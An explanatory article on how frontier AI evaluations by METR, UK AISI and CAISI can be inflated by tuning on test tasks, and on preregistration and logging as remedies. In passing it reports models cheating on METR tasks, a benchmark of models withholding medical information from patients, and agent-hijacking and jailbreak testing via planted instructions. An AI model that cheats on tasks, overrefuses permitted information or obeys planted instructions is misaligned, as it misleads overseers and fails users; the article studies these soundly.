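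The new tasks protected the 8-point gain from overfitting, but METR had chosen some of them based on how a similar agent performed. It first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on some task families and kept a family only if the agent had some success. METR acknowledges that this may exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability.

METR had little development time when it evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. Neither model exceeded the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so elicitation was unfinished by the standard of the 2024 guidelines.

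METR built the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR (2026) later used Triframe for GPT-5 and a simple loop called ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and tested whether the companies' own coding agents did better. Neither agent was clearly better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled datasets, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

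In this comparison, METR looked for technical faults on tasks where the companies' agents had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and re-scored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected. That search could only help the companies' agents, so it does not explain why they did not beat METR's scaffolds. But neither this comparison nor the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report names the tasks METR used to develop its scaffolds. If those tasks overlapped with the test suite, METR's scaffolds may have had an advantage that the companies' agents lacked.

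UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states a general policy of keeping elicitation tasks and test tasks separate.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gives more detail about its tests of agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a development set to pick the best of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then measured that attack's success on a test set.

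The assessment mentions no such separation for its tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. For each model, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). One of these tests had 30 requests. If all 30 jailbreaks really worked 20% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best would appear to work about 31% of the time.

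### Is an overestimate always on the safe side?

METR's rules are deliberately set to favor higher scores. If taking unnecessary precautions is a smaller mistake than letting a dangerous model through, inflating scores is a way to be cautious with little downside.

The argument works well when even a generous estimate falls below the level of concern. METR recalculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon with cheating counted as success and the seven faulty tasks removed, and got 5 hours 15 minutes. Even 20 hours would have been too short for the risks METR was considering, so the doubtful cases did not affect its conclusion. METR could not reach a conclusion this way for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose generous estimate was more than 270 hours, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

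Choosing a configuration by its score on the test tasks raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who promises extra precautions for any model that solves at least half the tasks, tests a model whose true success rate is 40%. On 50 tasks, a configuration chosen in advance would reach the threshold about 10% of the time. The best-scoring of ten equally good configurations would reach it about 40% of the time if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Some developers may accept that higher risk, but they should do so knowingly.

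A more serious objection is that an inflated score can still be an underestimate. Suppose a configuration's true success rate is 50%, the evaluator reports 60% after tuning on the test tasks, and a better scaffold would reach 75%. The reported score overstates the configuration's success rate by 10 points but understates what the model can do by 15. The evaluator can't infer the size of the underestimate from the size of the inflation. METR's protocol instead adds a deliberate safety margin for later improvements, and in its 2024 study METR tried to estimate how large that margin should be.

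Inflation can also make a new model look less dangerous by comparison. If months of tuning have inflated an older model's score by 10 points, a new model with a real 10-point advantage will appear no better. A developer might then argue that releasing it adds little risk. METR guarded against this by removing the same seven tasks from GPT-5's results. Both models' time horizons rose by about 28%, so their ratio stayed almost the same.

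Equal treatment is hard when evaluators spend more effort on some models than on others. According to Starace, METR's paper on time horizons reports two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two models and lighter elicitation for the rest. In its earlier study, METR did most of its work on GPT-4 and reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between them. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on mathematics benchmarks, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

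Evaluators with limited time can sensibly spend more of it on the models that most need it. UK AISI begins with quick automated tests and does more intensive work, including elicitation tailored to the model, when the first results are surprising or worrying. But a model with worrying first results may then score higher partly because it received more work, so scores from different stages are not directly comparable. A model with well-hidden abilities may also never get the extra work.

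### When tuning on the target is realistic

Apart from caution, another reason to tune on the test tasks is that it can reflect how someone would pursue a single goal. Someone who has one particular goal does not need a configuration that works elsewhere. If they can retry after seeing what went wrong, they will end up with a configuration fitted to that goal. A test that allows one attempt with a general scaffold will underestimate what they can achieve. The agents that revised their scaffolds while playing ARC-AGI-3 games show how large the advantage can be.

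UK AISI tries to match its elicitation to the people it is concerned about. It does more specialised work if they are likely to be motivated and well resourced, and uses realistic beginner prompts if they are inexperienced. An evaluator can use the same principle to decide whether to allow tuning on the test tasks.

An evaluator should tune or repair on the test tasks only if the real situation would also provide feedback. An evaluator may have full transcripts and an exact score within minutes, while someone outside a test may learn only that nothing happened. Tuning with the test's answers represents a person with equally good information, which few people have.

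There must also be repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the opportunity with probability d. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of eventual success is

p/(p + d − pd).

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success and each failure has a chance d of ending the opportunity, the chance of eventually succeeding is 84% when d is 1%, 34% when d is 10%, and 10% when d is 50%. The formula ignores feedback, which would raise p from one attempt to the next. Resetting the task after every failure in a test is equivalent to setting d to zero.

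Finally, the attempts must be affordable. If an evaluator spends thousands of dollars per task on automatic revision, the result applies only to people who could and would spend that much on one target. The cost of success should include the computation used in the search, even if the final attempt was cheap.

CAISI's two hijacking tests suit different assumptions about the attacker. The first used the public attack that worked best on a development set, which fits an attacker who can practise beforehand but must then use that attack on new tasks. The second used an automatic search to adapt attacks to each model, which fits an attacker who can keep testing. CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidates tried, repeated the search five times, and reported the median and the spread. The search covered only one kind of attack and one malicious task,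 so it provides little evidence of how the models would compare on others.

An evaluator can allow tuning on each test task and still keep the test tasks held out. The evaluator develops the search procedure on development tasks, freezes it, and then gives it a fixed number of attempts on each test task, with the feedback a real user would have. Within those attempts, the procedure may fit its configuration to the task as closely as possible. The score is the share of test tasks on which it succeeds. Lucky successes count, because a person with the same number of attempts could get lucky too. But the score does not measure how often a single attempt would succeed, or how well the final configuration would work on another task.

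Even this score may be too high if the evaluator has already improved the search procedure by watching it work on the same targets, because the score represents someone attempting the target for the first time.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains an extreme version of choosing separately for each task. METR combined the results of the best-performing agent on each task into an imaginary composite agent, whose time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR calls the 10-hour figure significantly biased upward and doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to it with only one attempt per task. Someone who could run every agent on a task and recognise a correct result would come much closer.

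## What should be fixed in advance and recorded along the way?

An evaluator may report that a search stopped after 20 candidates, or that nobody ran the held-out tasks until the end. Readers usually have to take these claims on trust. A plan dated before the results lets them compare the report with what the evaluator intended, and a log shows how the evaluator got from the plan to the score.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, defines preregistration as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials in this way. Psychologists took up the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

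The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its definition, a team documents, reviews, revises and approves its experiments and draft reports of the results before setting up the model it will test. The draft reports have empty tables, but they commit the team to particular comparisons. The definition doesn't mention publication. Internal approval may stop a team from changing its plans halfway, but outsiders can't check it.

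Because the team decides before anyone has run the model, it can approve a prompt tuned on other models or a method for tuning a prompt, but not a prompt tuned to this model.

### Configuration, search and analysis

An evaluator can fix in advance the final configuration, the search that will produce it, or the analysis of the scores. A thorough plan fixes the analysis and either the configuration or the search.

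| Fixed beforehand | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final configuration | Choosing a configuration by its held-out score | The configuration may suit the model badly, or may come from an unreported search |
| Search procedure, with its budget and selection rule | Searching until a good score turns up, or giving one model more attempts than another | The search may be unlucky or too short, and its development score is still inflated |
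| Analysis | Choosing the measure, exclusions or comparison that gives the best result | The evaluator may have tried many configurations on the same tasks |

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* treats a fixed configuration as a search procedure that returns the same configuration regardless of the results on the development tasks.

The analysis can affect the result as much as the configuration does. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could pick whichever one supported the conclusion they preferred.

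Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much freedom researchers have when they study a model's behaviour. The simulation measured anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

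### A registration and its log

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a new model with its predecessor on 105 command-line tasks. This example is invented, with an unrealistically small search budget so that the log fits in five lines. A short registration might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many held-out tasks does each model solve in one attempt, with a configuration tuned to it? |
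| Models | Exact versions, provider and dates of access |
| Tasks | 5 exploratory, 40 tuning and 60 held-out tasks, split by task family (list attached) |
| Earlier use | Nobody on the team has run the held-out tasks. The starting prompt comes from a public scaffold whose authors may have |
| Search | Three configurations per model, counting the starting one but not repairs made on the exploratory tasks. The same engineer spends up to two days on each model and may read tuning transcripts |
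| Selection | Highest score on the tuning tasks, with ties going to the earlier configuration |
| Final run | Starting and selected configurations, once on each held-out task |
| Analysis | Difference between the two models' selected configurations, with a 95% interval that allows for task families. Refusals and cheating count as failures |
| Crashes | Rerun a crashed attempt once, then count it as a failure. If more than 10% of attempts crash, repair the fault and rerun every task for both models |
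| Changes to the plan | The report will date and explain each one |

Researchers using Vaccaro's template also give the exact prompts, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and the number of prompt versions already tried. They can change the plan later if they write the rule for doing so in advance. For example, a researcher might plan to switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The crash rule in the table is another example.

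The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they discarded and the reason for the final choice. Each run needs a tag that marks it as debugging, development or final test. The log for the new model might read as follows.

| Run | Tag | What changed | Why | Effect | Decision |
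|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debugging | Command time limit raised from 30 to 120 seconds | Software installation stopped halfway in two exploratory tasks | Both installations finished | Kept |
| 2 | Development | Nothing (configuration A, the starting one) | Baseline | 17 of 40 | Kept |
| 3 | Development | Reminder to test the work before submitting it (B) | Six failures came from untested work | 22 of 40 | Selected |
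| 4 | Development | B with temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.3 (C) | The model dropped a sound plan in four tasks | 20 of 40 | Discarded |
| 5 | Final | Nothing (A and B) | Planned comparison | A 26 of 60, B 29 of 60 | Reported |

B beat C by only two tasks, so the log contains little evidence against a lower temperature. The reminder raised the score by 12.5 percentage points on the tuning tasks but only 5 on the held-out ones.

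The evaluator should tag each run as debugging or final before starting it. Otherwise, a disappointing final run can be relabelled as a debugging run afterwards. The International Network also recommends keeping the full transcripts and recording the model version, provider, settings and exact code version, because a log may be impossible to interpret later without these details.

### Registering before the model exists

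Registering a configuration offers little protection if the researcher has already tuned it on the same model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for p-hacking in studies that use language models to label data. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. For example, a researcher might reword a prompt or change the temperature until the labels support the desired conclusion, then report only that setup.

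Under the proposed protocol, the researcher uses current models to settle every detail of the study, then registers the plan along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the study on the first eligible model released after registration. The rule has to be precise enough for a third party to apply, and the plan should state what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

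Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where any finding would be false. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. Labeling 3% or more of them as AI-written counted as a false finding. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so choosing it in 53% or more of them counted as a false finding.

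They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration gave a false finding, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

| Task | False findings | Reappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) |

They also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had given false findings on the last model before registration, but only one of them did so again on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

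Many of the diary findings may have been luck. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53. A configuration that had just given a false finding was therefore hardly more likely than any other to give one on the next model. For the peer reviews, 23 of 197 combinations (12%) gave a false finding, so an earlier false finding from the same configuration roughly doubled the chance. Only two diary results reached 59%, the level a one-sided significance test would require, so the experiment is a weak test of the protocol against strong effects.

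Researchers need to commit to a configuration as well as wait for a new model, since four of the six models released after the registration gave a false finding with at least one configuration. A researcher could also register several configurations privately and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. If each of five configurations had an independent 27% chance of giving that result, at least one would do so about 80% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes plans public after a delay. The wait for a new model is short, with a median of about 10 days in their sample.

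### Does a fixed configuration understate a new model?

If a misleading configuration often stops working on the next model, a good one may too. An evaluator who freezes a prompt before seeing a new model may measure how well the old prompt suits the new model, and a safety evaluation run this way could miss a dangerous ability.

The International Network separates how models produce answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should stay constant if the evaluation is about a particular prompt, but an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do may need to adapt them.

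The evaluator can still guard against favoring one model by registering the search procedure instead of the configuration. Each model gets the same starting point, budget and selection rule, but may end up with a different prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* includes statistical methods for comparing systems at equal budgets, which require the evaluator to choose the budgets and comparisons beforehand.

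This makes the scores less comparable, because each now depends on how one search turned out. The held-out gains in the three searches by Lumer and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, some of which was measurement noise. If searches on two models each vary that much, and each model gets one search, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Averaging four searches per model instead of running one would halve that.

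Equal budgets can also favor one model. An engineer may know one company's models better, or an optimizer may work better with them. Testing twenty candidates takes more tokens on a model that writes long answers, so an equal token budget would give that model fewer candidates. The evaluator has to pick a unit for the budget, such as candidates or tokens, and name it in the plan.

Evaluators can restore some comparability by also running every model with one common configuration. Suppose model A scores 43% and model B 30% with the common configuration, and equal searches for better configurations raise their scores to 48% and 47%. The gap shrinks from 13 points to one, which suggests that B's score depends much more on its setup. Readers can see this only if the evaluator publishes both pairs of scores.

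When the aim is to find dangerous abilities, a fixed maximum budget can leave the model under-elicited, because engineers may have to stop while they still see obvious faults. The plan could instead set a minimum amount of work and use METR's stopping rule, which depends on the types of failure that remain. A fair comparison with other models would then need a separate search at equal budgets.

### Four registered studies of scaffold search

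Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, used preregistration in four studies. They began with an earlier search that had apparently improved a small model tuned on research into ageing. Audits found that the gain came from questions where the original setup had given no readable answer. The program had also been sending the model the reference answers. A repeat on new questions had reproduced the gain because it used the same faulty program.

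Xu and Chen registered each study's hypotheses, margins and decision rules before running anything on the replication or test questions. One hypothesis was that a plain setup, with the model's step-by-step thinking switched off, would score no more than 5 points below prompts tuned by GEPA.

In the third study's 12 tests, this hypothesis held seven times, failed four times and was inconclusive once. All four failures were on judging the sentiment of financial news, where the tuned prompts scored 12 to 14 points higher than the plain setup on the test questions. Four of the seven successes were trivial because the search had returned the prompt it started from, so the test compared the plain setup with itself.

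A registered plan can also leave out an important comparison. The second study's plan included only a comparison with the plain setup. Two tuned prompts beat that setup by 34 points on a 14-billion-parameter model, but they scored about 54%, no better than giving one fixed answer to every question of the same kind. Xu and Chen added this fixed-answer baseline to their next plan, and the tuned prompts for financial news clearly beat it.

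A frozen program can still contain errors. Xu and Chen planted known faults in their pipeline, such as counting unreadable answers as option A, to see whether repeating the test would expose them. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the repeat reproduced the distortion to within 5 points, although in seven of those the size of the distortion followed largely from how they had built the fault. For finding the leaked answers, checking the number of tokens sent against the intended request worked better than repeating the test.

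During the third study, Xu and Chen changed their planned rules for stopping or restarting a search, so some searches continued when the frozen program would have halted them. They made these changes before running any replication or test questions.

The fourth study tested whether tuning a prompt on questions with lopsided answers makes it neglect the rarer answer. In their plan, Xu and Chen promised to save digital fingerprints of every request before the replication runs began, but they did not do so in time. They disclosed this beforehand, but classified it as a deviation only after seeing the results, when Codex raised it in a review. Under their own rule, a single deviation made every result descriptive, including the five of 12 claims that had met their criteria, though none of the numbers changed.

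The small number of searches is a bigger weakness than the missing fingerprints. With five searches per condition, one model recognised the rarer answer 17.3 points less often after lopsided tuning, but the interval was wide, from 1.9 to 32.6 points. A pilot had already shown that five searches would be too few for the intended precision.

### Registered and actual tests in *IatroBench*

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The study covered six models and 60 scenarios, and Gringras registered eight hypotheses before the main run. An appendix compares each registered test with the one actually run and shows where they differ.

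| Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Score every main-run response with the detailed method, and use no pilot data | 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot, and only 245 of 3,600 main-run responses received one |
| Use no system prompt | Every model received a generic one |
| Test for omissions using scenario averages, without empty answers | The test used individual responses and gave empty answers the worst score |
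| Compare the three most safety-trained models with the three least | A description replaced the statistical test |
| Have physicians check the detailed scores | The physicians checked a different AI judge |

Changing the omissions test from the registered method raised the number of models with significant omissions from five to all six in the published analysis. The p-value for the main finding, 0.003, comes from a combined test of five models that was not in the plan. The registered tests of individual models were significant for three of the five after correction.

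Because Gringras published these differences, readers can give more weight to the registered results. The missing physician check is harder to make up for, since Claude Opus 4.6 both produced the detailed scores and was one of the models tested.

Registration also kept a failed prediction on record in Gringras's study, as it did in Hu and Tang's. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients, but the correlation across five models was only 0.10. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant.

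### What still rests on trust

A time stamp shows when a plan existed, but not what the researcher had already run. Vaccaro acknowledges that a researcher could search widely and then register only the setup that worked. The template includes a question about how many versions the researcher has tried, but a researcher can lie. Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier, particularly if researchers also share raw outputs. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final configuration but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones, so it is not a substitute for a public record.

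Honest researchers may also be unable to prove when they froze their plans. Xu and Chen published fingerprints of their plans, which let readers check that the files haven't changed. But the freeze times of the first three plans are recorded only in a private repository, while the fourth has an independent time stamp from a public registry.

A model's public release date is stronger evidence, since outsiders could not have tuned on the model before then. For developers and government testers who receive models early, the relevant date is when they first had access, which outsiders usually can't verify. Access logs from the model's provider would help, as would a third party that held the test tasks and counted every run on them.

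A registration also doesn't show how often other teams, including whoever built the evaluator's starting scaffold, have used the same tasks. The plan should therefore state where the starting configuration came from and which scores on the held-out tasks the evaluator's team had already seen. For stronger protection, the evaluator can apply the next-model idea to tasks by freezing the configuration and then scoring it on tasks written afterwards.
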